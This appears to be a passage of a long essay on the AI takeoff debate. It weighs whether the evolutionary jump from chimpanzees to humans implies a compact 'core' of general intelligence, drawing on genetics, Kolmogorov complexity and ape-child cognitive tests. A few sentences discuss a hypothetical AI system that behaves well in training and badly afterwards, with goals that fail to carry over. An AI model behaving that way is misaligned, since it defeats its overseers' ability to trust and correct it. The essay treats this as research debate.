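Hominid brains seem to have grown faster over time, which he could have used to argue that each improvement made the next one easier. He declined to, because intensifying selection would produce the same curve without any such effect. He mentioned a claim that genetic change in humans had sped up a hundredfold since the start of farming, although much of that change may involve traits such as milk digestion.

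The concession is narrower than Christiano's theory, because selection for better brains is not the same as selection for technology or culture. But it complicates the argument for a core. Yudkowsky wrote that strong selection should lead us to suspect a very large gap in ability that took a lot of selection to produce, rather than a large gain from a little selection. That is hard to reconcile with the premise that the biological change was small. He answers that complicated machinery has to evolve in sequence, so even intense selection could not have rebuilt the brain in the time available.

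In the 2021 exchange he conceded a little more, agreeing that generality might rise along a somewhat different curve when engineers aim for it, since neither humans nor chimpanzees evolved to be general. He called the rest of Christiano's case an argument from ignorance. In his view, Christiano noted that circumstances had changed and then went back to assuming smooth progress, without working out what the new curve would be.

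His positive reply is based on the breadth of human abilities. Natural selection adds genes slowly, so it cannot have added very many since the split from chimpanzees. If so many subjects came within reach at once, there must be a short route from an ape's mind to a general one, whatever evolution was selecting for. He listed parts of this mind that he thinks chimpanzees already have: perception they can use for imagining, a library of concepts, memory for events, and memory for skills. He suggested that adding some reflection to these gives a human.

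This reply doesn't depend on how fast the change was, so Christiano's argument doesn't affect it. Its weakness is that apes who became much better at learning from one another would also gain ability in many subjects at once, because they could learn whatever their culture came to know.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree less about whether a general mechanism exists than about what would happen once AI systems had it. Christiano argued that if an ability to learn anything is so valuable, AI designers will accept slower or more expensive systems to get it early, while those systems are still weak in other ways. Yudkowsky found it very plausible that generality would first appear in AI systems less sophisticated than a chimpanzee's brain.

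### Why other animals have so little culture

Ngo thought the argument had received too little scrutiny for its influence, and he wrote *Continuing the takeoffs debate* to test it. He divides the skills behind human intelligence into general ones such as memory and abstraction, social ones such as reading emotions, and cultural ones such as language, imitation and teaching. Chimpanzees are fairly good at the general and social skills but very poor at the cultural ones. No animal other than humans has even a simple language, although parrots can pronounce words. Ngo considers three possible explanations and gives a rough probability that each is the most important.

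He puts a 40 per cent probability on advanced cultural skills not being much use to a species until its other skills are nearly human. In the fidelity model, culture becomes far more valuable as copying becomes more accurate. Accurate copying may depend on memory and social understanding, and culture may also be more valuable in larger groups. On this explanation, the jump was abrupt because culture becomes much more useful only once a species' other skills are nearly human, and selection for different traits would not have made the jump more gradual.

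Ngo gives a 45 per cent probability to Christiano's own explanation, that selection did not directly favour cultural skills in other species. Language is no use to a speaker without a listener, listeners have to worry about lies, and speakers who share something valuable may get nothing back. Ngo doubts that these obstacles are decisive, because animals have evolved other kinds of altruism, often starting among relatives, and Laland suggests that language started that way too. He still considers this explanation the most likely, because he finds it plausible that a few thousand years of strong artificial selection could give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

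The remaining 15 per cent goes to the possibility that cultural skills are too complex for other animals to evolve. Human infants learn language very easily, and if that ability builds on earlier improvements in general thinking, chimpanzees may have lacked those improvements. This possibility is the closest to Yudkowsky's view, although the improvements need not form a compact core.

The separate percentages make the first two explanations look more distinct than they are. If culture brings a chimpanzee no benefit, selection won't favour it, so the first explanation also implies the second. They differ only if a little culture would have helped chimpanzees as a group without giving the individuals who had it more offspring.

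Ngo also questions whether AI developers would do better than evolution. They too may overlook a simple improvement for years because nobody thinks of it or experts dismiss it. He gives the example of neural networks, which the field neglected after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published their critical book *Perceptrons*. He doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted that it could help chimpanzees so much. Developers also leave most of the detailed design to a training process they don't fully understand, and may be unable to specify the abilities they want. Ngo acknowledges that they have one advantage over evolution, which is that they can look at humans to see which abilities matter.

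Ngo put the probability that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture at 50 per cent, and the probability that developers will continually pursue all simple, powerful improvements to AI at 30 per cent. A commenter pointed out that if Christiano needs both claims to be true and they are independent, he has only a 15 per cent chance of being right. Ngo replied that he had changed his mind only slightly. He said that once a debate reaches a reply to a reply to an argument, people should be less confident that it is still about the right thing.

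### Breeding monkeys for civilisation

The AI researcher Rohin Shah, replying to *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, objected that Ngo was asking the wrong questions. Shah thought simple changes could obviously make chimpanzees better at culture, since humans would hardly have evolved otherwise. He also thought it didn't matter much whether engineers were better than evolution at finding improvements. Even if they weren't, he would expect steady progress as long as they kept selecting AI systems for usefulness, whereas evolution never selected chimpanzees for progress towards civilisation.

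He compared this to a physics student who needs abstract algebra and picks it up quickly after years of practice with related mathematics. The student's skill at algebra would jump suddenly, while their skill at physics would not. It would be odd to say that the student had been learning algebra badly when they had been trying to learn something else.

Ngo thought that, because culture eventually helped humans reproduce a great deal, one could say either that evolution wasn't selecting for culture or that it was selecting for reproduction and did it badly. Shah agreed that the second description wasn't false, but thought it was useless for prediction. He asked whether a monkey with a mutation that gave it a little culture would have more offspring. If so, selection should already have been favouring such mutations, and their absence needs another explanation. Otherwise, Christiano's explanation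 looks right.

Ngo proposed a thought experiment in which someone breeds monkeys over many generations, always choosing those that seem to be making the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah thought the monkeys would get there much more gradually than our ancestors did. Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking that the path would be about as abrupt as ours. He chose monkeys because chimpanzees may already be so close to the threshold that a jump is unavoidable.

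Shah's condition is that the breeders may reward early signs of intelligence or culture. They need this because no monkey has made measurable progress towards a steam engine, so they couldn't select for that directly. But they also need to know which early signs lead to the abilities they want. Breeders who had seen humans might choose well, but breeders who hadn't might spend thousands of generations on monkeys that were good at opening boxes. The thought experiment therefore raises Ngo's worry about what developers overlook again. A smooth path wouldn't disprove a core either, because monkeys could acquire a general mechanism gradually.

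### Learning that died with the learner

Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, explains the jump from chimpanzees to humans by how much learning had been going to waste. An animal's brain learns throughout its life, but in most species nearly everything it has learned is lost when the animal dies. Only the genes are passed on, and they change very little from one generation to the next.

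Pope estimates how much learning was wasted before culture could preserve it. A brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while natural selection takes a single step. If culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of what people learn, it still advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as the genes. On this account, our ancestors' brains improved smoothly for a long time with little visible gain in ability. Then culture let their learning accumulate, and human abilities rose sharply.

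Evolution could end this waste only once, so on Pope's account the jump was a one-time gain. He also rejects the idea of a core more directly than Christiano does. In his view, humans became so general because each generation widened the range of things the next could learn, not because of a small change in brain design. He thinks AI training has no comparable waste to end, because developers don't delete a system after billions of steps of learning and keep only a slight adjustment to its design. He compares evolution to a car company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, so other carmakers can learn little from its accident record. He allows that AI might still advance very quickly for other reasons, such as AI systems doing AI research.

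Pope similarly objects to treating contraception as evidence that a system's goals can differ from what it was trained for. Yudkowsky and Soares treat our ancestors' environment as the training and modern life as the test. But each brain starts learning afresh. People who use contraception today learned from different experiences than their ancestors did, so it isn't surprising that they behave differently. Soares could reply that genes still supply the pleasures and pains that guide this learning, and that these no longer track reproduction very well. Even so, Pope's objection weakens the parallel with a single AI system that behaves well in training and badly afterwards.

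### What started culture

The researcher Jan Kulveit thinks Pope has the evolutionary history wrong, because other animals pass on what they learn too. Young animals watch their parents hunt, and some birds teach their young to find food. Beavers leave dams to their descendants, and a mother's hormones can prepare her young for the conditions she has lived through. If passing on what would otherwise be lost at death were enough to produce a civilisation, many species should have built one.

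Pope's own arithmetic strengthens this objection. It implies that if a species preserved only one ten-millionth of what its members learned, its culture would still advance about 120 times as fast as its genes. Chimpanzees have had tool traditions for a long time, but their culture has not advanced at anything like that rate.

Pope answers that in other species these channels are already full. Each generation of chimpanzees learns about as much from its elders as it passes on, so the total doesn't grow, whereas human culture keeps adding to it. This fits the fidelity model, in which copying errors cancel out new discoveries when fidelity is below a threshold. But the threshold itself then needs explaining. Kulveit objects that Pope explains neither how large it was nor why only humans crossed it, and Pope agrees that a store of wasted learning was necessary for the jump but not sufficient.

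Kulveit also doubts that the channels were full. In two regions of the monkey brain, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it. He takes this to mean that monkeys could copy far more than they do, and that they pass on so little because passing on more would bring them little benefit. The neurons are weak evidence that monkeys could copy more, since recognising an action is much easier than learning it by watching. His point about the benefit may still be right, and it is close to Christiano's explanation.

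He lists several events that might have started the human ascent. Our ancestors may have begun competing to outwit each other, started living in larger groups, or become tamer and so better at cooperating. Fire may have freed energy that had gone into digestion. Or ideas may have begun to spread like a virus once each carrier passed them to more than one other person on average, the same threshold as in the fidelity model.

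If the important change was that people passed on more and more information, AI systems may have nothing similar to discover. But Kulveit thinks the change may have been more like plugging a modem into an old telephone line, which suddenly carries far more data over the same wire. The first symbolic language could have worked this way. He points out that people have taught some sign language to apes, which suggests that ape brains could already use something no ape had invented. Such an invention can arrive suddenly. Like a core, it is compact and useful for many subjects, but it spreads from brain to brain and need not be in the genes.

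Studying living people may not reveal which of these came first, because genes have been adapting to culture for roughly ten thousand generations. Children's talent for imitation may be a result of culture and not the change that started it, just as a chihuahua's harmlessness is a result of domestication and not a trait of its wolf ancestors. This is a problem for explanations of how humans first pulled ahead that rely on tests of modern children.

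Pope's conclusion that human evolution provides no evidence about how fast AI will improve depends on our understanding what caused the human jump and on that cause being absent from AI development. Kulveit denies that we understand the cause, and for the same reason he doubts that the human case can support strong predictions of a sudden jump in AI. His objection weakens Christiano's argument less than Pope's, because Christiano needs only a reasonable chance that a change in selection caused the jump, while Pope needs to know what caused it.

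## Whether small biological changes imply a small core

Pope and Kulveit can disagree about what caused the human jump because fossils and living animals provide so little evidence about it. Geneticists can look for causes more directly. They compare human DNA with that of other apes, identify changes in the human lineage, and put those changes into other animals or remove them from human tissue. Their results also test the first premise of the argument for a core, that evolution changed little between the last common ancestor and modern humans.

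### How much DNA changed

The claim that humans and chimpanzees share 99 per cent of their DNA comes from early comparisons of protein-coding DNA, which is a small fraction of the genome. *Differences between human and chimpanzee genomes and their implications in gene expression* notes that the claim lasted until 2005, when researchers published a nearly complete chimpanzee genome. Single-letter differences accounted for 1.23 per cent, and insertions and deletions added about 3 per cent. *The Role of DNA Insertions in Phenotypic Differentiation* reports roughly 35 million single-letter differences and 5 million insertions and deletions.

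The 2005 genome left out much of the repetitive DNA because laboratories could not yet piece it together. In 2025 Yoo and colleagues filled nearly all of these gaps in six ape species. The last three rows of the table come from their work.

| Type of difference | Amount |
|---|---|
| Single letters, humans and chimpanzees | about 35 million (1.23%) |
| Insertions and deletions, humans and chimpanzees | about 5 million (about 3%) |
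| DNA without a simple one-to-one match, across ape species | 12.5–27.3% of a genome |
| Large chromosome rearrangements, humans and other great apes | 26 |
| Protein-coding genes gained, duplicated or lost, humans and each other ape | slightly over 1,000 |

The new percentages are much higher than the old one, but they measure something different. A book that repeats a chapter by accident has thousands of extra words but only one printing mistake. Much of the unmatched DNA consists of repeats near the middles and ends of chromosomes, where alignment software also works badly. On the short arms of some chromosomes, hardly any sequence matches between species, but the two copies within one person can also resemble different reference chromosomes. DNA that varies this much within a single healthy person is unlikely to explain human abilities such as algebra.

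Human and chimpanzee proteins differ very little. According to *Apparent differences between human and chimp proteomes are reduced*, 29 per cent of matching proteins are identical, and the rest differ in no more than 1 per cent of their amino acids. Most of these differences probably spread by chance, and some shrink when researchers allow for variation among living people.

The premise that the change was small is still fairly plausible given the new genomes. But the number of DNA letters that differ is a poor measure of the change's size, because most differences have no effect and a few may have large ones.

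### Changes in how genes are used

If the proteins are nearly the same, the important changes may affect when and where cells make them. *Can a few non-coding mutations make a human brain?* reports that mammals have preserved more than twice as much DNA outside the protein-coding parts as inside them, which gave evolution more DNA to act on. Researchers have therefore searched this DNA for *human accelerated regions*, which *Human evolution* describes as short sequences that barely changed in other mammals for a very long time but changed far more than expected on the human line.

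Many human accelerated regions act as enhancers, stretches of DNA that raise the activity of a gene. In *Many human accelerated regions are developmental enhancers*, Capra, Erwin and colleagues (2013) predicted that at least 30 per cent of 2,649 regions have this role. They put the human and chimpanzee versions of 29 regions into mouse embryos. Twenty-four regions switched on a marker gene, but the two versions seemed to act differently in only five.

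The number of regions depends on the method, and different teams' lists overlap only modestly. Yoo and colleagues counted 3,268 rapidly changed regions on the human lineage, more than twice as many as in earlier, incomplete genomes. They counted any region that had changed a lot, regardless of how much it had changed in other mammals, so their list includes places where DNA mutates often. *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes* refines the search with seven more sets of human chromosomes, which help separate changes that all humans share from ones that vary between people.

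One region on Yoo and colleagues' list lies in *ADCYAP1*, a gene that is less active in the human brain area controlling speech movements than in the matching area of macaques. Songbirds show a similar reduction in the cells they use for song. This suggests that the region contributes to vocal control, which would help with language, but it is hard to see how it could be a general reasoning mechanism.

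Laboratories can now edit such regions and observe the effects. In *A human-specific enhancer fine-tunes radial glia potency and corticogenesis* (2025), Liu, Mosti and colleagues replaced a mouse enhancer called HARE5 with the human version. The mice's neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles most complex thinking in mammals, grew larger and had more neurons. Using human and chimpanzee cells, the team traced the human enhancer's stronger effect to four human-specific changes. The 2026 review *So Fragile, So Human* describes another experiment, in which a single variant in an accelerated region raised the activity of the gene *SOCS2* and made human neurons grow longer branches.

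These results fit many small adjustments better than one decisive switch. They don't rule one out, because nobody has tested most of the regions, and a change that matters only in a living, thinking adult would not show up in cells grown in a dish.

### Genes that only humans have

Genes are sometimes copied by accident, and a copy can acquire a new function. *ARHGAP11B* arose about five million years ago as a partial copy of an older gene. *Transcriptional Regulators and Human-Specific/Primate-Specific Genes in Neocortical Neurogenesis* describes a later single-letter mutation that changed how cells cut and join the gene's RNA, which gave the protein a new ending. Without that mutation, the gene doesn't have its effect on the brain.

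This multiplies *basal progenitors*, cells whose divisions supply the growing neocortex with neurons. When researchers added the gene to mouse embryos, the normally smooth neocortex formed folds in about half the cases, according to *Human-Specific Genes, Cortical Progenitor Cells, and Microcephaly*. In ferrets, Kalebic, Gilardi and colleagues (2018), in *Human-specific ARHGAP11B induces hallmarks of neocortical expansion in developing ferret neocortex*, found that the gene also prolonged the period in which the brain makes neurons. Those experiments made the gene unusually active. Heide, Haffner and colleagues (2020), in *Human-specific ARHGAP11B increases size and folding of primate neocortex*, instead gave marmoset fetuses the gene with its human control sequence, and the fetuses' neocortex still grew larger and more folded.

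Marmosets are only distantly related to us, and nobody can do the same experiment on a chimpanzee fetus. *Human-specific ARHGAP11B ensures human-like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids* (Fischer, Fernández Ortuño et al., 2022) reports a test in organoids, which are clumps of brain-like tissue a few millimetres across, grown from chimpanzee and human stem cells. When the chimpanzee organoids were about 50 days old, the team injected DNA containing ARHGAP11B into their hollow spaces and used electric pulses to move it into the surrounding cells. Two days later, the share of treated cells that had become basal progenitors was twice as high as in organoids without the gene. When the team blocked the protein in human organoids, the number of basal progenitors fell to the chimpanzee level.

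That result is remarkably clean for a single gene, but it applies only to one stage of development, and more progenitors don't guarantee a better mind. The most direct evidence on ability comes from adult mice that carried the gene from conception and had a larger neocortex. They showed better "memory flexibility". In MPI-CBG's *Human-specific gene makes mice smarter*, the biologist Wieland Huttner takes this as a sign of improved cognition.

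*NOTCH2NL*, another family of copied genes, delays when progenitors stop dividing and become neurons. Fiddes and colleagues reported in 2018 that adding the genes slowed this change and deleting them from human tissue sped it up. People who are missing the stretch of chromosome 1 between these genes tend to have small heads, and people with an extra copy of it tend to have large ones, but that stretch contains other genes too.

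The third well-studied gene, *SRGAP2C*, affects the connections between neurons more than their number. It appeared two to three million years ago, shortly before the main growth of the human brain, and interferes with the older gene it came from. Schmidt, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *A human-specific modifier of cortical connectivity and circuit function*, bred mice whose cortical neurons carried it. They traced the neurons' inputs with a modified rabies virus, which passes backwards from a neuron to the neurons that send it signals. Neurons with the human gene received more inputs from other parts of the cortex, near and far, but no more from deeper brain regions. They also responded more reliably when something touched the mouse's whiskers.

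Thirsty mice then had to tell two rough surfaces apart with their whiskers and lick the correct water spout. In the first group, 62.5 per cent of ordinary mice learned the task within 50 daily sessions, compared with 88.9 per cent of those with the gene. The results in a second group were almost the same, at 58.3 and 90.9 per cent. With about 20 mice of each kind, the difference is only just statistically significant, but the agreement between the two groups makes it more believable.

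In monkeys the same gene had a slower effect that changed with age. *Brain developmental and cortical connectivity changes in transgenic monkeys* (Meng, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes macaques with one to six copies of it at random places in their DNA. At three months their brains were smaller than those of ordinary macaques, but they were still growing after three years, when the others had stopped. At three to four years old they took longer to pick food out of small holes, but at seven to eight they were faster and succeeded more often. The pattern is suggestive because humans also have unusually long childhoods. But the comparison of brain growth involved only four transgenic and four ordinary macaques, too few for much confidence about behaviour.

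These genes add neurons and connections, which fits the view that the human brain is a larger primate brain. *SRGAP2C* comes closest to the algorithmic change Yudkowsky proposes, since new connections can change how a brain processes information. But no animal in these experiments did anything its species normally can't do.

### The FOXP2 story

*FOXP2* shows how easily people can give one gene too much credit. In 2001, Lai and colleagues studied a London family in which about half the members had severe difficulty with speech, and traced the problem to a change in one DNA letter of this gene. The next year, Enard and colleagues reported that the human protein differs from the chimpanzee version at two places. Patterns in the surrounding DNA also suggested that natural selection had spread a new version of the gene within the last 200,000 years. For a while, it seemed that a recent mutation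 in *FOXP2* had given our species language.

Two later findings removed most of the support for this. In 2007, Krause and colleagues found that Neanderthals had the same two changes, so the changes must be older than our species. In *No Evidence for Recent Selection at FOXP2 among Diverse Human Populations* (2018), Atkinson and colleagues repeated the search for selection with many more genomes, including many more from Africa. They no longer found the signal, and they attributed its appearance in the original study to a small and unrepresentative sample.

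The gene still matters for speech, since damaging it causes difficulties. But that doesn't show that the gene explains why humans can speak and chimpanzees can't. The two changes in the protein may still have helped our ancestors to speak long before modern humans appeared.

### Differences in wiring

The *arcuate fasciculus* is a bundle of nerve fibres that links language areas at the front of the brain with others in the temporal lobe, at the side. Rilling and colleagues traced it in 2008 with a type of brain scan that follows the movement of water along fibres. In humans, a strong branch of the bundle reached into the middle and lower temporal lobe, where the brain stores much of its knowledge of word meanings. This branch was much weaker in chimpanzees, and the team didn't find it in macaques.

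In *Long arcuate fasciculus in wild and captive chimpanzees* (2025), Becker and colleagues scanned preserved chimpanzee brains at higher resolution and found that the bundle reaches the middle temporal lobe, a connection that had seemed likely to be new in humans. The human version is far stronger, so evolution seems to have enlarged an existing connection. Scans of this kind show roughly where fibres run, not what signals they carry. A new way of reasoning could depend on fine connections that no scanner can detect, so the wiring evidence is compatible with Yudkowsky's view but gives it little support.

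### A short difference between two long designs

Suppose that the premise is true and the change was small. Proponents still need to show that what the change produced is compact, and here they have to be careful about what they are measuring. Computer scientists define K(*x*), the *Kolmogorov complexity* of *x*, as the length in bits of the shortest program that prints *x*. K(*x* given *y*) is the length of the shortest program that prints *x* when it already has *y*. Let *H* be the inherited design of a human and *A* that of the ancestor. Then

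K(*H*) ≤ K(*A*) + K(*H* given *A*) + a small constant

because one can always produce the human design by first printing the ancestor's and then editing it. The argument from chimpanzees concerns the second term. Even if that term is tiny, K(*A*) can be as large as one likes.

The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. Each is one of four, so it takes two bits to record, and the whole genome takes roughly 775 megabytes. About half of the 35 million single-letter differences between the human and chimpanzee genomes arose on the human line, and a complete list of those changes would take about 23 megabytes. That is enough to specify very elaborate machinery, but most of the changes spread by chance. If selection favoured 10,000 of them, a list giving the position and new letter of each would take about 33 bits per change, or 41 kilobytes in all, which is about the size of a seven-thousand-word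 essay.

So proponents can reasonably say that the edit was short. But even if only a tenth of the ancestor's genome does anything useful, that tenth takes about 78 megabytes to write out, nearly two thousand times as much as the edit. Some of it would compress, since genomes contain repeated sequences, but nobody expects it to shrink to the length of an essay.

If one short program can turn the ancestor's design into the human one and another can turn it back, the two designs must be about equally complex. The human mind is then simple only if the ancestor's mind was already simple, and the difference between them doesn't show whether it was.

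Yudkowsky could reply that his core is a short principle, not the whole brain. But a principle that is short given an ape's brain may be very long without one. The instruction "plan the next step" takes only four words if a planner already exists to carry it out. The chimpanzee comparison supports a core that is short given an ape's brain, but anyone building a mind from scratch needs to know how long the core is without one.

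### A calculator with one new instruction

An example from computing shows why both sides find the comparison convincing. A hypothetical calculator program has 50,000 lines of code. It can multiply, divide, take square roots, solve equations and store results. It can also run a user's list of operations once, from top to bottom.

A fixed list of steps has a serious limitation, which is that some problems need more steps than the list contains. Suppose we want the largest number that divides both 252 and 105. Dividing 252 by 105 leaves 42, dividing 105 by 42 leaves 21, and dividing 42 by 21 leaves nothing, so the answer is 21. This pair took three divisions, but others need ten or a thousand, and no fixed list of divisions is long enough for every pair.

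A programmer now adds twenty lines of code that let a user write a *conditional jump*, an instruction such as "if the result isn't zero, go back to line 1". The user can now write a program of four or five lines that finds the greatest common divisor of any two numbers. Given enough memory, the calculator can run every algorithm that any computer can run, including ones for chess, weather forecasting and writing music. This small addition produces a sudden and enormous improvement, which extends to subjects the programmer never considered.

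Yudkowsky could cite much of this in his favor. A small addition to a large, otherwise ordinary machine can give it a general ability all at once. The principle behind general computation is also short in absolute terms, whatever calculator one starts from. Marvin Minsky proved in the 1960s that a machine can run any algorithm, given suitably coded input, with only two counters and instructions to add one, subtract one, and jump if a counter is at zero.

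His critics can point out that Minsky's machine is impractical because it takes an enormous number of steps to do simple arithmetic, and that the upgraded calculator is useful mainly because of the 50,000 lines it already had. If the human brain resembles that calculator, someone who discovered only the twenty lines would still be far from having a working mind.

Other explanations of the human gap fit the example too. Henrich could say that a calculator with a jump still does nothing until someone writes programs for it, and that people needed thousands of generations to write theirs. Cantlon and Piantadosi could say that the ape's calculator already had a jump but only enough memory for three-line programs. The analogy can't be used to choose between these explanations, because it assumes what was missing. The missing piece also can't literally have been a jump, because animal brains had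 loops and could repeat an action until it succeeded long before there were apes.

### One gene, many structures

A small change in DNA also need not produce a single new mechanism in the mind, because one gene can alter many structures at once. The macaques with *SRGAP2C* differed from ordinary ones in how fast their brains grew, the insulation of their nerve fibres, the number of deep-layer neurons before birth, and how often they woke at night. If they had also become better at reasoning, having one new gene would not show that they had one new mechanism for reasoning. The improvement might have come from many separate changes.

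Conversely, a single compact mechanism might need a hundred mutations before it worked, some to build it and others to feed and cool the brain that contained it. We can therefore infer little about the number of mental changes from the number of genetic ones. A gene's effects depend on how an embryo grows, and the instructions for that growth belong to *A*.

The argument that evolution had time for only a few complicated additions also assumes that the human abilities chimpanzees lack evolved after the two lines split. But the last common ancestor may have been more intelligent than living chimpanzees, whose line then lost much of that intelligence. Human intelligence could then be an old collection of specialised machinery that only our ancestors kept, and the six million years since the split would not limit its complexity.

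It is hard to use ancient tools to disprove the idea that chimpanzees lost abilities our common ancestor had. Archaeologists have found chimpanzee nut-cracking stones about 4,300 years old in Ivory Coast that resemble modern ones, but this covers less than a thousandth of the time since the split, and tools made of wood or leaves would have rotted. The family tree gives a better reason for doubt, because gorillas and orangutans don't speak or do algebra either. If the lost abilities were older than the gorilla line, gorillas must have lost them separately. If they arose later, a single loss before chimpanzees and bonobos split would be enough, but the abilities would first have had to evolve in the roughly five million years between the gorilla split and our own, no longer than the human line has had since. An addition on the human line alone is the simpler explanation. Smaller losses in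 chimpanzees are still quite possible, and they would make the human gain look larger than it was.

### What observers can conclude

A short genetic change may also have been an unlikely one. Suppose that 100,000 young are born in each of 250,000 generations, or 25 billion in total, and that any given change to a single DNA letter occurs in one birth in 250 million. A useful one-letter change would then arise about a hundred times, so evolution would very probably produce it. Now suppose that the useful change needs two letters, and that either mutation is fatal without the other. Both would have to arise in the same birth, and the chance of that happening even once is less than one in a million, although the change is only twice as long to describe.

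We can't dismiss such a change just because it was unlikely. As Yudkowsky puts it, where intelligence doesn't evolve, "there is no one to observe its absence". Astronomers descended from apes will find the same history whether apes lead to astronomers on one planet in ten or one in a million. Some philosophers think we should still favour the higher figure, because it implies many more observers and so makes our own existence less surprising. This principle, the *self-indication assumption*, is controversial, partly because it favours any theory with a larger population, however odd the theory is otherwise.

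Observers can learn something from timing without taking a side on that question. Shulman and Bostrom's lockpickers showed that very improbable steps should lie far apart in the history of a lucky planet. With *n* such steps at random times in a habitable period *T*, the chance that a particular gap is shorter than *g* is

1 − (1 − *g*/*T*)^*n*

Great apes with fairly large brains have existed for perhaps 20 million years, so if the step from ape to human was one of six steps in five billion years, it came within 20 million years of becoming possible. The chance of so short a gap is about 2.4 per cent, which is decent evidence against a wildly improbable last step, but it can't exclude moderate luck. If apes had only one chance in twenty of producing a technological species before they died out, the fossil record on the planets where they succeeded could look much like ours.

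Animals outside our own line give evidence free of this bias, because we would be here to study crows whether or not crows were clever. Crows, octopuses and dolphins all evolved flexible problem-solving separately from apes, so evolution probably reaches roughly that level without much luck. None of them went further, but this is limited evidence that going further is hard, because the first species to build telescopes will find no others with telescopes, even if several were on their way to building them.

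### From compact to separable

Suppose, finally, that the core exists and is compact in the strict sense, with a short description that doesn't presuppose an ape brain. Yudkowsky and Soares also treat the core as something that could serve almost any goal, and they rely on this when they argue that an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations better than the goals its makers intended. A mind is *separable* if someone could replace its goals without weakening its abilities.

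Some compact systems have separable parts. A simple chess program has one part that searches through possible moves and another that scores the resulting positions. If a programmer reverses the scores, the program will play just as skilfully to lose, with no change to the search code.

Natural selection shows that a general optimiser can have a very short description without having a separate goal that anyone could swap. It needs only inheritance, variation, and differences in how many offspring survive. Its standard is reproduction, and no separate part of the process could be changed to give it a different one. A farmer who breeds cows for milk changes which animals reproduce, but selection still favours whatever leads to more calves on that farm.

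Human minds seem to lie somewhere between the two. Adult skills are partly separable from goals, since a chemist can use the same knowledge to make fertiliser or explosives, and people with similar abilities devote their lives to very different ends. But if Tomasello, Henrich and Ngo are right, children acquire those skills because they care about other people, watch them closely and want to do as they do. A child without any of these motives would probably grow up with far less ability. Even a compact core might need certain interests in order to develop, and then be able to serve many other goals.

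The animal experiments contain one small piece of evidence on the question. Schmidt and colleagues checked whether mice with *SRGAP2C* learned better only because they were thirstier and wanted the water more. These mice drank no more than ordinary ones, so there was no sign that they wanted the reward more. The macaque results are harder to interpret. When food lay behind a transparent plate, macaques with the human gene were less likely to reach straight for it and hit the plate. Meng and colleagues count this as better thinking, but it could equally be a weaker impulse to grab, which is closer to a change in what the animal wants.

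## How apes and children compare on the same tests

Psychologists give apes and young children the same problems to find out whether humans are much more able before culture has taught them very much. If human minds simply handle more information, as Cantlon and Piantadosi think, children should beat apes at nearly everything. If Tomasello and Henrich are right, children should begin with an advantage mainly in learning from other people and gain the rest later. Christiano's argument implies the two species should be close at tasks both have always had to do, such as remembering where food is. Yudkowsky expects individual humans to reason much better in general, but he hasn't said at what age this should appear, so his view is hard to test on toddlers.

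### Sixteen tasks for three species

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children. The chimpanzees, aged 3 to 21, were at sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, and the orangutans, aged 3 to 10, were at a care centre in Indonesia. The children were two and a half. They had been talking for about a year but were still several years from school. Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 tasks. Ten were physical, involving space, quantities and causes, and six were social.

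| Task (per cent correct) | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember where a reward is | 91 | 95 | 85 |
| Track a reward that moves out of sight | 79 | 64 | 60 |
| Track a reward after a rotation | 55 | 56 | 46 |
| Track a reward after containers change places | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| Choose the larger amount | 71 | 66 | 64 |
| Choose the larger amount after an addition | 64 | 69 | 61 |
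| Find a reward from the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Find a reward from the shape it makes | 83 | 68 | 64 |
| Reach a reward with a stick | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Choose a tool that will work | 71 | 61 | 63 |
| **Physical average** | **68** | **68** | **59** |
| Copy a demonstrated solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Understand a hint about a reward's location | 84 | 63 | 65 |
| Point to get a hidden reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |
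| Choose gestures that suit where the other person is looking | 59 | 34 | 26 |
| Follow someone's gaze | 45 | 22 | 17 |
| Work out what someone was trying to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |
| **Social average** | **74** | **36** | **33** |

Children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks, and children scored about twice as high as either ape species on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues took this as strong support for the cultural intelligence hypothesis. A general improvement in memory or learning should have helped with both kinds of task, so they saw no evidence that humans are more intelligent all round. In their view, a toddler still understands the physical world about as well as the common ancestor did. The tie on the physical tasks also fits Christiano's argument.

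However, the averages depend heavily on two tasks. One of them, reaching a reward with a stick, was a single trial, and the chimpanzees, whose average age was ten, were probably better with sticks than toddlers. Without the stick task, the children would average about 73 per cent on the physical tests and the chimpanzees about 67. The children did better on all three causal tasks that required a judgement before acting, such as working out from a rattle where the food was.

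Copying, which had only three trials, accounts for about half of the children's lead over the chimpanzees on the social tests. Without it, the lead shrinks from 38 points to 20. In one of the trials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Cultural intelligence’ gives toddlers advantage over chimps*, an experimenter showed how to open a plastic tube with a treat inside. The toddlers followed the example, while the apes tried to bite the tube or break it.

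Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that their results could also mean that humans are better at understanding hidden causes of every kind, including other people's thoughts. That would be closer to the general ability Yudkowsky describes, although the researchers suspect that it evolved for understanding people and only later extended to physical problems.

### Objections to the comparison

All the testers were human. De Waal, Boesch and Horner (2008) objected in *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes* that this handicaps apes mainly on social tasks. The children also had a parent beside them and heard spoken instructions, while the apes were alone and confined. Apes can learn very well by watching a familiar member of their own species, and wild groups have many local traditions.

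In a reply printed with the letter, Herrmann and colleagues argued that most of these differences would have hurt the apes on the physical tasks too, so only the tester's species could explain a gap that was mainly social. They argued against this explanation by noting that the children were shyer than the apes with unfamiliar people and objects, and that an ape's boldness didn't predict its social score. The one earlier study that had compared human and ape demonstrators found no difference. They added that apes do learn from others but often prefer to solve a problem in their own way.

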